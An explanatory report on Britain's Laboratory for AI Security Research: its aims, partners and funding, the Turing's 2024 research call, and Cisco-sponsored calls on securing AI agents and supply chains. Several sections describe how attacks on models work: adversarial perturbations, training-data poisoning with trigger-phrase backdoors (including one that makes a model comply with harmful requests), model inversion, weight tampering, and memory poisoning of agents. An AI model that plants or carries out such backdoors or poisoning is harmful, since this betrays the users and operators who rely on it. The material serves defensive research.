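# The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research: its stated aims and research themes

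## What the laboratory is and what ministers said it was for

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British partnership of government bodies, universities and companies that studies how artificial intelligence affects national security. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, announced it on 25 November 2024 at a NATO cyber defence conference in London. LASR pays for doctoral students and university research, and it helps companies turn security research into products. It began with £8.22 million of public money.

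It is hard to say what LASR is for, in large part because "AI security" is a loose term. It can mean protecting an AI model from tampering, such as one a bank uses to catch fraud. It can also mean using AI to detect intruders on the bank's network, or defending against intruders who used AI to write their malicious software. These problems need quite different research, and official accounts of LASR have referred to each of them at various times.

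### The partners

The Cabinet Office and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly issued the launch press release, according to Markson's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024). The release, which the defence trade association ADS republished as *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), lists ten partners. Six are state bodies: the Foreign Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, its public-facing arm the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and the AI Safety Institute, a government team that tests advanced AI models. The University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal are the delivery partners, which carry out the work. The government also wanted to bring in friendly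 countries, beginning with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

The delivery partners explained their shares of the work in Plexal's *LASR work commences*. Horton (2024) reported the substance of that statement on 19 December 2024 in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*. Oxford mainly trains researchers. Five departments (computer science, engineering science, mathematics, physics and statistics) support a first group of ten doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. Alongside them, the university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which studies how well countries can protect themselves against cyber attack, examines national preparedness and AI supply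 chains. An AI supply chain is everything an AI system depends on: data, models, software, hardware and the firms that provide them.

The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, works to understand the weaknesses of models, detect when someone has interfered with a model, and build safeguards to prevent malicious use. It also brings in researchers from other universities.

Queen's University Belfast contributes through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies, which runs a hub where companies and academics develop AI and cyber security together. The centre's deputy director, Paul Miller, gave two examples of research already under way there when LASR began. One team was trying to make AI-based malware detectors withstand malware designed to fool them. Another was applying formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification,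 to the AI models in autonomous vehicles. Plexal, which works with industry, runs a dedicated space in London where firms, investors and researchers meet, and it tries to get products to market.

In his speech, McFadden announced a laboratory "at the University of Oxford", which suggests a single physical site. Oxford claims "a lead role" but calls LASR a partnership, as do the other partners. In its launch notice, LASR (2024) quoted McFadden's announcement with an ellipsis in place of the words "at the University of Oxford". The partners' description fits the facts better, since the research takes place in Oxford, Belfast and at the Turing, while the industrial side meets in Plexal's London space.

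### The wording of the purpose, 2024 to 2026

McFadden described what the laboratory would do in only one sentence of *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*. He said that it would gather experts from industry, universities and government "to assess the impact of AI on our national security". Taken literally, he promised an assessment, not tools or protection for anyone's systems. Most of the speech concerns Russia, with shorter passages on China, North Korea and Iran, and he lists the laboratory as the first of three ways to strengthen collective defences.

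In the press release of the same day, McFadden adds that AI can "create better cyber defence tools" and can help intelligence agencies to collect, analyse and produce more useful intelligence. The government's published text of the speech omits this passage, although Defence Online also carried it. McFadden may have cut it on the day. The passage describes what AI can do but does not direct the laboratory to do it. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, came closer to an instruction when he tied the new laboratory to "detecting, disrupting and deterring adversaries" who would use AI against the UK. The Reuters report *Britain, NATO must stay ahead in 'new AI arms race'* (Piper, 2024) named one adversary, Russia, whose use of AI the laboratory was also to understand better.

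When the delivery partners started work in December 2024, they gave a more technical description, saying their researchers would "explore vulnerabilities in AI systems". Neither the speech nor the press release had mentioned this subject.

McFadden discussed LASR again on 7 May 2025 at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. In the speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025) called the idea behind LASR simple: to "accelerate innovation and research into how AI can protect our national security". In November the emphasis had been mainly on measuring AI's impact, while here it is on using AI for protection. But a few sentences later McFadden returned to the earlier wording and described research into "the impact of AI on national security". One phrase in a speech about economic growth is not enough to show a change of policy.

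LASR's own websites are more careful. The one hosted by Plexal defines AI security as "protecting and safeguarding AI systems, models, infrastructure and data" from attack, and says LASR's task is to reduce the security risks "to and from AI". A notice for a Turing event, The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, also uses "to and from", and adds skills and British leadership in AI security and governance. LASR's 2026 *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives the fullest statement of purpose, which is to strengthen national security and defence "while supporting commercial advantage", and so to enable "better detection, disruption and deterring of threats to and from AI". In 2024 Doughty had spoken of detecting, disrupting and deterring adversaries rather than threats, which might come from a criminal gang or a careless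 supplier as easily as from a foreign state.

The commercial purpose predates that page. LASR's launch notice mentioned supporting growth, and in December 2024 the partners and the government committed to commercialising research "where appropriate". By 2026 the commercial aim had moved from the surrounding text into the statement of purpose.

### Four aims, stated and inferred

These texts suggest four aims: to assess how AI affects national security, to protect AI systems against attack, to use AI for cyber defence, and to counter hostile states' use of AI. None of the texts contains this list, and the evidence is stronger for some aims than for others.

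McFadden stated the first aim outright in both speeches. The laboratory's name suggests the aim of protecting AI systems, and its partners have stated it plainly since December 2024, but ministers neither stated nor suggested it at the launch. Someone who had heard only the launch speech would have expected analysts writing threat assessments, but ten doctoral students were about to start work on the security of machine learning.

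The evidence that LASR aims to use AI for cyber defence is weaker. The press release contains only the general remark about better tools. McFadden's phrase of May 2025 comes closest to stating this aim, but "national security" is far wider than cyber defence, so the narrower meaning has to be inferred. Firmer evidence comes from LASR's description of Queen's University Belfast, whose centre is to work with companies on "AI-based security technologies". The aim is therefore explicit for one partner, and it is reasonable to infer it for the laboratory as a whole.

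Countering hostile states is clearly an aim of the laboratory, though not stated in those words. Doughty spoke of adversaries, McFadden named four countries, and the Turing undertook to help the UK stay ahead of "hostile actors". Nobody explained how a research laboratory would counter them. It could study Russia's use of AI, but disrupting and deterring that use sounds more like work for GCHQ, which is a partner but publishes little about what it does.

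The list omits two other possible aims. Better intelligence gathering appears in the November press release but not in later public descriptions. The intelligence agencies may be pursuing it in secret, but one sentence in a press release is too little evidence to count it as an aim of the laboratory. Economic growth is mentioned nearly everywhere, but it concerns who should benefit from the research and gives no guidance on what to study.

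### Security of AI, AI for security, AI-enabled threats

*AI Cybersecurity*, from Oxford's GCSCC, divides the subject into three categories that help to sort the laboratory's aims. Security of AI concerns the risks to systems that use AI, such as an attacker corrupting a model's training data. AI for security is the use of AI to strengthen defences, for instance by detecting attacks sooner. AI-enabled threats are attacks that AI makes faster, larger or more sophisticated, such as AI-assisted hacking and fraud with faked voices or video.

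Protecting AI systems falls under security of AI, where most of the technical research is in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems. Cyber defence with AI falls under AI for security. Hostile states' use of AI is only part of AI-enabled threats, because the centre also includes criminals' use in that category. The remaining aim, assessing AI's effect on national security, spans all three angles, which is probably why it worked so well as a minister's one-line summary.

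LASR's websites often refer to threats "to" and "from" AI, but this phrase covers only two of the scheme's categories. Threats "to" AI fall under security of AI, and threats "from" AI are AI-enabled threats. The phrase omits the use of AI as a defensive tool, which McFadden made central in May 2025.

A project can fall into both categories, because a defender who relies on AI also has to secure that AI. Using the Belfast detector to catch malware is AI for security. If somebody writes malware to evade the detector, it becomes a target itself, and making it robust is security of AI.

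The centre also divides the subject by scale, into the individual AI system, the wider ecosystem of firms and sectors around it, and the global environment of states. Most of the doctoral and Turing work concerns individual systems, while the centre's own work concerns the two larger scales. The centre has drafted a metric of a country's readiness for AI-related cyber risks. Mongolia and Cyprus were the first to try it, in 2025, as GCSCC (2025) reported after a conference where researchers also presented LASR projects. The centre credits the metric to its work with the UK Government, without naming LASR.

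### Money and people

The £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, which departments across government share for urgent threats to national security. The government called LASR's model "catalytic", the fund's own term, meaning that public money would come first and industry's would follow. According to the UK Government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025), the fund tends to pay for trials that departments can later take up at scale, and in cyber security it has often drawn in private money. The report lists £124.57 million of spending on "cyber and tech" for the year, with no separate line for LASR. The first grant was modest for a body that is supposed to keep the country ahead in an "arms race". Even if all of it had fallen within that year, it would have made up less than 7 per cent of the fund's cyber and tech spending.

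In May 2025 McFadden promised another £7 million for LASR's research over the next financial year and gave the first count of what it had funded: ten doctorates at Oxford, a team of nine researchers at the Turing, and research at "8 other leading UK universities". He named two of the eight, Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster. Queen's is also a delivery partner, so at most seven of the eight are newcomers. The accompanying UK Government press release, *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses*, has the same figures. On the same day the American networking company Cisco became LASR's first industry partner of its kind.

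LASR's funding after that is harder to trace. In February 2026 the Security Minister, Jarvis (2026), told Parliament that the fund would allot £118.5 million to cyber and tech in 2026-27, £107.5 million in 2027-28 and £100.5 million in 2028-29. The statement gives no figure for LASR, and a fifth of the allocations for the last two years could still be reassigned. Published accounts might not show LASR's share either, because the government withholds some of the fund's programmes as too sensitive, according to UK Government's *Integrated Security Fund (ISF)* (2026).

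The UK Government has since announced larger sums for related purposes. In April 2026 it announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, to go through existing schemes of the science department and the NCSC. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that £130 million for AI cyber defence followed in October. It is unclear whether LASR will receive any of this money. The government's National Cyber Action Plan might have clarified this, but officials have repeatedly delayed it. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) gives the new target as 9 December 2026.

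### Overlap with the AI Security Institute

*UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), published by the trade site Telecoms.com the day after the launch, called the announcement "somewhat vague" about what the threats from AI were and said the AI Safety Institute "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". The first complaint was fair, because apart from a mention of North Korean hackers, the ministers had given almost no concrete example of a threat, and they had not mentioned attacks on AI systems at all.

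The AI Security Institute dates from November 2023, though the government gave it that name later. Its *Our Research Agenda* names LASR as a partner and says that the institute, LASR and the NCSC try to identify ways in which AI could bring about seriously harmful cyber attacks. The institute's staff then work out which skills a model would need for such an attack and test whether models have them. By the time of the agenda, they had built more than 80 automated tests. They also had human experts probe the models directly, since automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do.

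The institute starts from the most advanced models and asks what harm they could cause. Cyber attacks are one of the harms it studies, along with dangerous uses of science, crime, the manipulation of people and AI systems that escape human control. It tests leading models before and after release, which the UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists among the institute's key actions, and reports its findings to governments and the developers. LASR's partners mostly start with an AI system that somebody already uses or wants to use, and ask what an attacker could do to it. That system need not be advanced. A small malware detector that protects household devices would be of little interest to the institute, but it is the sort of system Belfast works on. The institute is a team inside government, whereas LASR divides its funding among universities and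 companies and hopes that some of the results will sell.

The work of LASR and the institute still overlaps. Both study AI-enabled cyber attacks. Both also work on the safeguards that keep people from misusing a model, which the Turing lists among its tasks for LASR and which the institute tests routinely. Lord Vallance, the science minister, more or less conceded the overlap in a parliamentary answer of January 2025, *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Vallance, 2025). He wrote that the institute, LASR and the NCSC were working together on how cyber security and AI security interact, and were coordinating "where there are shared objectives". He did not specify those objectives or which body would lead on them.

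## Protecting AI models: the Alan Turing Institute's 2024 research call

In the summer of 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, one of LASR's founding partners, invited British universities to bid for funding for AI security research. The call document, *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), lists 39 numbered topics on attacks on AI systems. It goes into far more technical detail than the ministers' statements at LASR's launch, which did not mention such attacks. Bids closed on 2 September, twelve weeks before McFadden announced LASR.

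### The terms, and the link to LASR

Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000 before VAT. Only UK universities and research institutes could apply, and they had little time because the Alan Turing Institute opened the call only on 21 August. Projects were to last three to six months and finish by 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose a further year's work, but the Institute did not promise to fund it.

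The Turing wanted a theorist to lead each project and preferred analytical solutions to experimental results. It also asked researchers to report dead ends, which academics usually leave out of their papers. This was sensible because a few months is enough time to find that an idea for a proof fails, but short for completing one. Researchers had to give the Turing a final report and any code they wrote. Outsiders may never read about the failures, however, because researchers needed the Turing's approval to publish, which it agreed not to withhold unreasonably.

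The document does not name LASR or link the call to it. The Alan Turing Institute described the call as part of a multi-year programme in AI security, run closely with government agencies, which would fit a laboratory that ministers had not yet announced. Another hint comes from Plexal, which later became LASR's link to industry. In its *AI Security Challenge*, an undated invitation to companies, Plexal reused four of the Turing's five headings and promised news "very soon" of an AI security project that it did not name. LASR now describes the Turing's contribution as "programmes of curated research in academia", which fits this call. The same people may well have planned both the call and LASR, but the evidence is circumstantial, so the call is best read as the agenda of the Turing, a founding partner, and not as LASR's own.

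Three of the five headings concern the AI model itself. Model security covers a model's structure, data security covers the information it learns from and processes, and learning security covers how it is trained. The other two headings cover wider cyber security, including a model's origins, and tests of how much AI could help attackers. The Turing sorted its questions by the part of the system at risk, so the same attack can appear under several headings. Poisoning, the planting of harmful training data, appears under every heading except data security, where a newcomer would look for it first.

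### Adversarial examples and the stability question

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, gives each possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x that it classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

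‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers measure size in different ways, for instance by the biggest change to any one pixel. If ε is small enough, a person won't notice the change.

Such changes exist because small effects add up. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel with a positive weight is raised by 0.01 and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by 0.01, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. An attacker who has the model can calculate which way to change each pixel, and one who doesn't can often find out by trial and error.

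The Alan Turing Institute asked whether a model's stability is a good measure of trust, and whether a Lipschitz condition could support claims about security. A Lipschitz condition is a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose that the correct class leads its closest rival by 0.6, and that this lead changes by at most 3 for each unit of change in the input. After a change δ,

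lead ≥ 0.6 − 3‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2, so no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer. A change of 0.1, for example, leaves a lead of at least 0.3. Changes of 0.2 or more might or might not flip it. This kind of guarantee covers every attack below the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas testing covers only the attacks somebody tried.

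Anyone running the model can read off the 0.6, but the 3 is much harder to establish. The simplest method is to find the most that each layer of the network can stretch a change and multiply the results. If each of ten layers can at most double it, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the guaranteed distance shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.0006. The true limit might still be close to 3, because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most, but this method can't establish that. An exact calculation has to consider which artificial neurons switch on and off together, and a hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice between exact methods, which can take a great deal of computation, and faster approximations,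 which often guarantee nothing useful even when the model is robust.

Large language models add another difficulty because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a text. Replacing "now" with "not" alters one letter but can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. *Position* (2025), a paper on guarantees of this sort, usually called certified robustness, argues that the method is still far from ready for wide use.

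Even a good guarantee would only partly answer the Turing's question. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but useless. Stability against small changes also does not protect against an attacker who makes a large one, such as sticking a bright label on a road sign. The guarantee also applies only to one exact version of a model. The Alan Turing Institute was interested in models that engineers compress to fit on phones or industrial sensors, often by rounding the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Institute reported mixed evidence on whether rounding makes models easier or harder to attack. If rounding cut the lead in the example to 0.5, the safe distance would fall to about 0.17, assuming the limit of 3 still holds, which someone would have to recheck.

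### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can use an adversarial example without access to the training process. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier and plants harmful material in the model's training data. The aim may be to make the model worse in general, to make it fail on chosen inputs, or to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger.

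The Turing wanted to know how much data an attacker would have to control, and whether defenders could remove poisoned samples before training or a backdoor afterwards. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first question. The team came from the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Turing, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be 260 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues needed only about 420,000.

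They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Thirty-six were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all in the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

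The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Souly and colleagues point out that bigger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. If the pattern holds, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives the attacker more places to insert the same number of documents.

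The team then checked whether the result depended on the gibberish. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

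These experiments do not amount to a full attack on a commercial model. The team did not plant documents on the web for a company to collect, or test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Both behaviours were also crude, and it is unclear whether a backdoor that made an AI system leak files only in certain circumstances would need many more examples. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current commercial standards, so the figure of 250 may not hold for larger models.

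Proving a limit on the damage that poisoned data can do is closer to the theoretical work that the Turing wanted. Sosnin and colleagues, based at Imperial College London and the Turing, wrote the attacker's choice of poisoned data, every step of training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The attacker replaces the original data set D with an altered version D′, chosen from a permitted set to maximise J(M(D′)), where M is the training procedure and J measures the harm done to the finished model. A solver then searches for the worst permitted attack. If it finishes, it has found an attack that works and proved that no other permitted attack does more harm.

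The solver finishes only on very small problems. In checks on a finished model, the weights are fixed numbers, but here they depend on the poisoned data, so the solver has to multiply unknowns by unknowns at every step of training. The team used models with a single linear layer. On an artificial data set of 100 training points, with an hour of computing time, the solver could prove the exact worst case only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. With more changed labels, it still gave a valid but inexact limit. The proofs also assume that the starting weights and the order of the data stay fixed. This was still progress, because on the same problems the existing approximate methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0 per cent.

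So exact proof is available for a model with a handful of weights, but the attack works on one with 13 billion. For models between those sizes, defenders have to look for backdoors with no guarantee of finding them. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a programme in which teams examined models' weights for signs of tampering and tried to work out a model's trigger from the model itself. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that security needs defences at every stage of the AI supply chain, and that detecting and removing backdoors is still difficult enough to need more research. *AI Integrity* (2026), which calls the machine learning side of the problem "genuinely unsolved", recommends new programmes at government research agencies, including Britain's ARIA. In one of these programmes, some teams would subvert models and others would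 try to detect the tampering.

### Getting training data back out

An attacker may want a model's training data more than the model itself, particularly if the data includes medical records or intelligence reports. One method is model inversion, in which the attacker starts from an output and looks for inputs that would produce it. The Alan Turing Institute described this in terms of the pre-image, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. With a face recognition system, the attacker might fix the output "this is Alice" and adjust an image to maximise the model's confidence in that output. The result can resemble Alice, even though the attacker never had a photograph of her. Most of the pre-image is likely to be meaningless noise, so the attacker also needs some idea of what faces look like.

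The Alan Turing Institute asked whether a model's structure could guarantee resistance to inversion. Any such guarantee is probably limited, since a model that reliably recognises a person's face must have learned something about it.

In training data reconstruction the attacker works from the model's parameters instead. The simplest example is a model with one linear layer whose weights all start at zero, trained on a single picture. Each step of ordinary training adds some multiple of the picture to the weights, so they end up as a scaled copy of the picture, which anyone with access to the weights can recover. With thousands of pictures the copies blend together, and with many layers the relationship between pictures and weights becomes much more complicated, but some of the information remains. In 2024 the Turing judged that such attacks worked only on simpler models but that progress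 was rapid. It also worried that compressing a model, or converting it into the format a device needs, might expose private data that had been harder to find in the original.

The call mentions differential privacy as one defence, which usually means adding random noise during training so that any particular result is almost as likely with one person's record as without it. In the strict version with a privacy setting of 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the Turing wanted guarantees that keep performance reasonable. Another defence, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The Turing called it a gold standard but noted that it does not yet scale to models of modern size. Even with this encryption, a model that its owner decrypts and releases can still reveal data it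 memorised.

Much of the data security heading is about telling real data from data that an AI system produced. The Turing wanted statistical tests that could flag a suspicious sample with little or no knowledge of the model behind it, and ways to spot a few altered frames in a video. These methods would be at least as useful for judging evidence as for protecting models.

### Tampering with weights

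Someone who can write to a model's file can edit the weights directly, without touching the training data. If the owner has kept a trusted copy, comparing the two files reveals the change. Tampering is harder to detect when the model comes from elsewhere and there is no trusted copy. The Alan Turing Institute asked whether defenders could detect interference from the model's behaviour alone.

Backdoors will probably be difficult to find by trying different inputs. Suppose a defender knows that the trigger is a string of five lower-case letters. There are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, such strings, so trying a million of them would give about an 8 per cent chance of finding the trigger. Real defenders do not know the trigger's form, so their chances are worse unless the backdoor leaves other traces. That is a good reason for the Turing's interest in examining models' internal workings. It asked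 what defenders could learn from the activity of individual neurons when they have full access to a model, and whether topology, the mathematics of shapes that survive stretching, could distinguish genuine models from manipulated ones.

Owners can use the same kind of edit to protect their models. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) change a small number of weights in a finished image model. A "stain" is secret behaviour that owners can later use to identify their model. A "lock" makes the model unusable unless a small patch appears in the corner of the image. The researchers prove limits on how often the mechanism will respond by mistake and report little effect on the unlocked model's performance.

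The Turing had also asked about locking, but to guard against malicious use, and it wanted the safeguards built into the learning process, not added afterwards. Sutton and colleagues designed their lock to protect intellectual property and to work without retraining. Their method is also a little worrying for defenders, because a saboteur would want to make a few edits that barely affect normal performance.

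### The search for LASR-funded papers

It is hard to name a published paper on model security that LASR certainly funded. In the acknowledgements of the 2025 poisoning study, Souly and colleagues thank "His Majesty's Government" for its support but do not mention LASR, although some of them worked at the Turing and Oxford, both founding partners of LASR. The exact work on poisoning by Sosnin and colleagues is a slightly stronger candidate. They credit the Turing's Defence and Security programme, which also ran the 2024 call, and an agreement between the Turing and GCHQ, also a LASR partner. But they do not name LASR either, and the Turing worked with GCHQ on other things.

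Timing may explain some of the silence. The University of Oxford expected its first ten doctoral students to carry out fundamental as well as applied research, and a doctorate begun around the end of 2024 would normally run until 2027 or 2028. Government funders also do not always ask to be credited by name. Still, as of March 2026, LASR's public research page, *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment*, listed no papers. It listed three "opportunity areas" in which LASR invites research or products: AI supply chains, AI agents, and the computing infrastructure on which AI runs. A poisoned model downloaded from the internet would fall under supply chains, but the page had no separate category for stability, inversion or most of the mathematics the Turing requested in 2024.

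## Securing AI agents and supply chains: the programmes backed by Cisco

Cisco has sponsored calls to small companies in two of LASR's opportunity areas, AI supply chains and AI agents. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools or other systems with limited human direction. The calls give far more detail than ministers have about what LASR wants people to build. LASR also lists a call for the remaining area, infrastructure, which includes networks and access controls, with dates in early 2026 and a two-sentence description. The call on agents covered some of the same topics.

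### How the calls work

Cisco became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. In *Strengthening AI Security*, Cisco promised expertise to protect AI and counter AI-enabled threats. LASR says the collaboration also includes GCHQ and the NCSC, and expects it to produce demonstrator projects from the North West. Cisco's announcements do not give the size of its financial contribution.

In an opportunity call, LASR describes problems, and small British companies apply to work on them. Plexal runs the programme. The chosen companies get funding, mentoring, desk space in London and a place to test their products. They have six to ten weeks to show that an idea is feasible.

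Plexal had tried a version of this before Cisco joined. LASR (2024) invited applications for LASR Validate, its first programme, in December 2024. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* explains that the six companies chosen had six weeks to learn about problems in sectors such as finance and defence and to propose a proof of concept. eCora seals applications inside secure hardware so that whoever runs the machine cannot see into them. Fendr monitors what staff put into AI tools, because its founders had seen sensitive code leak into a language model. Syncrosis tries to detect poisoned queries, and Aeris-UK simulates attacks on systems to find their weak points. Fuzzy Labs helps engineers put models into use, which is only partly a security problem. Pytilia uses analysts' feedback to reduce the false alarms that AI models raise. LASR later said that Validate had shaped its next programmes, which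 were narrower.

### The 2025 call on agents

Plexal announced the call on agents on 18 June 2025 (Plexal, *News and views*). The programme's page (LASR, 2025) gives the deadline as 15 September, which is hard to reconcile with Plexal's plan for ten weeks of work from late August to the end of October. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) gave the deadline as 9 July. LASR's general list of opportunities puts the call in early 2026, after the programme had finished. Such details on LASR's website need some caution, since its homepage has had "Lorem ipsum" filler where doctoral vacancies should be.

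LASR set three problems: how agents find and recognise each other, what they retrieve and where they process it, and how to protect the platform that runs them. A hypothetical example shows how these fit together. A water company uses an agent to maintain its pumps. The agent requests the current manual from the pump manufacturer's agent, reads it, and sets the bearing temperature at which a pump shuts itself down. The limit in the genuine manual is 80°C, but somebody has changed it to 110°C in a copy, which would let the bearings burn out.

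#### Finding and recognising other agents

LASR wanted "the DNS and HTTPS of agents". DNS is the internet's directory, which turns a website's name into an address. HTTPS lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and encrypts the data sent between them. Agents from different companies need something similar, or an attacker can register an agent under a false name and wait for others to contact it. LASR told applicants that it was drawing on Cisco's "Internet of Agents" project, so Cisco had some influence on the research problem as well as on the funding.

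In the water company's case, the manufacturer's agent would hold a private key, and a body that both companies trust would vouch for the matching public key. The water company's agent sends a random number, the other agent signs it, and the water company checks the signature. An impostor without the private key fails the check and cannot deliver the tampered manual. But the check only establishes who sent the manual. If the attacker has altered the file in the manufacturer's own document store, the genuine agent will pass the check and send the false manual.

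#### Controlling retrieval and processing

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. LASR wanted to ensure that agents retrieve only material they are allowed to see, that this material is accurate, and that sensitive data is processed in a secure, isolated environment.

A permission check does nothing about the false manual, because a maintenance agent is supposed to read manuals. The useful check here is on integrity. The manufacturer computes a digest H(d), a short string that depends on every character of the manual d, and signs it. The water company computes the digest of the copy it received, d′, and rejects the copy if

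H(d′) ≠ H(d).

Changing 80 to 110 changes the digest, so this catches an alteration made in the document store after signing. It misses an alteration made before signing, such as a dishonest employee's edit to a draft of the manual. An engineer's informal notes may not be signed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a LASR-supported report by Plexal and GCSCC, lists poisoned retrieval data among the ways to get a backdoor into a system already in use.

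Confidential computing, which LASR included in the same problem, isolates data in protected hardware while a program works on it, so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. This would keep the water company's pump readings private, but it would not help with the manual, because the protected program would use 110 in the same way as 80.

#### Hardening the platform

For the platform problem, LASR asked for tools to protect the software around AI agents: the services that pass messages between them, the stores that hold their memory, the pipelines that deliver new code and prompts, and the controllers that assign work. It explicitly excluded the agents' own behaviour. It wanted only verified components to run, and agents to have "least privilege", meaning no more access than their task requires.

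The water company could let its agent propose a shutdown temperature but not apply one, or could make the pump controller refuse anything above 90°C. Either measure would stop the agent from automatically applying the manual's figure of 110°C. But an attacker who knows the limit could write 89 instead, and an engineer might approve it because it matches the manual. The false figure may also remain in the agent's memory after someone corrects the manual, and the agent could use it again months later. LASR calls this sort of attack memory poisoning.

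Using several checks helps, but less so when one attack can defeat more than one of them. If each of the three caught 90 per cent of tampered manuals, and their failures were unrelated, one in a thousand would get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But an employee who alters the manual before signing it always gets past both the identity check and the digest check, leaving only the third check, which misses one in ten. A company that bought separate products for LASR's three problems would need to know about such shared failures, which testing each product alone would not reveal.

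It is unclear which companies worked on these problems. LASR says participants refined their technical approaches and tested their assumptions, but does not name the companies. When the next call opened, Plexal said only that the collaboration had discovered "a group of novel companies". Plexal's headlines up to March 2026 include profiles of four Validate companies but no announcement of an agent group.

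### The supply chain call

LASR announced the next call on 1 December in *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025). According to LASR's programme page, *AI Supply Chain Security*, applications closed on 17 December and the work ran for eight weeks, from 23 February to 17 April 2026. Plexal gave a later deadline of 5 January, which may have been an extension.

All three parts of the call concern critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. One part covers "edge" devices, meaning sensors, cameras, drones and industrial controllers that run AI models locally instead of in a data centre. An attacker may be able to pick up such a device and copy its model, and the device may have too little power or bandwidth for regular updates. LASR suggested automatic patching that can return to the previous version if an update goes wrong.

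Another part covers the origin of models and data. The Turing's 2024 research call had already raised the question of where a model comes from. LASR put much the same problem to companies in plainer words: "Where did this model come from? Who trained it?" It also asked what data the developers used and whether anyone had since modified the model. The number of models makes these questions difficult to answer. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 2.5 million public models by February 2026.

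LASR suggested signing a model's weights, as carmakers sign vehicle software so that a car's computers run only signed software. The digest check used on the pump manual also works on a file of weights. It detects changes made to the weights after the developer signed them, but not problems introduced during training. A developer could unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it, so a model with a backdoor could still have a valid signature.

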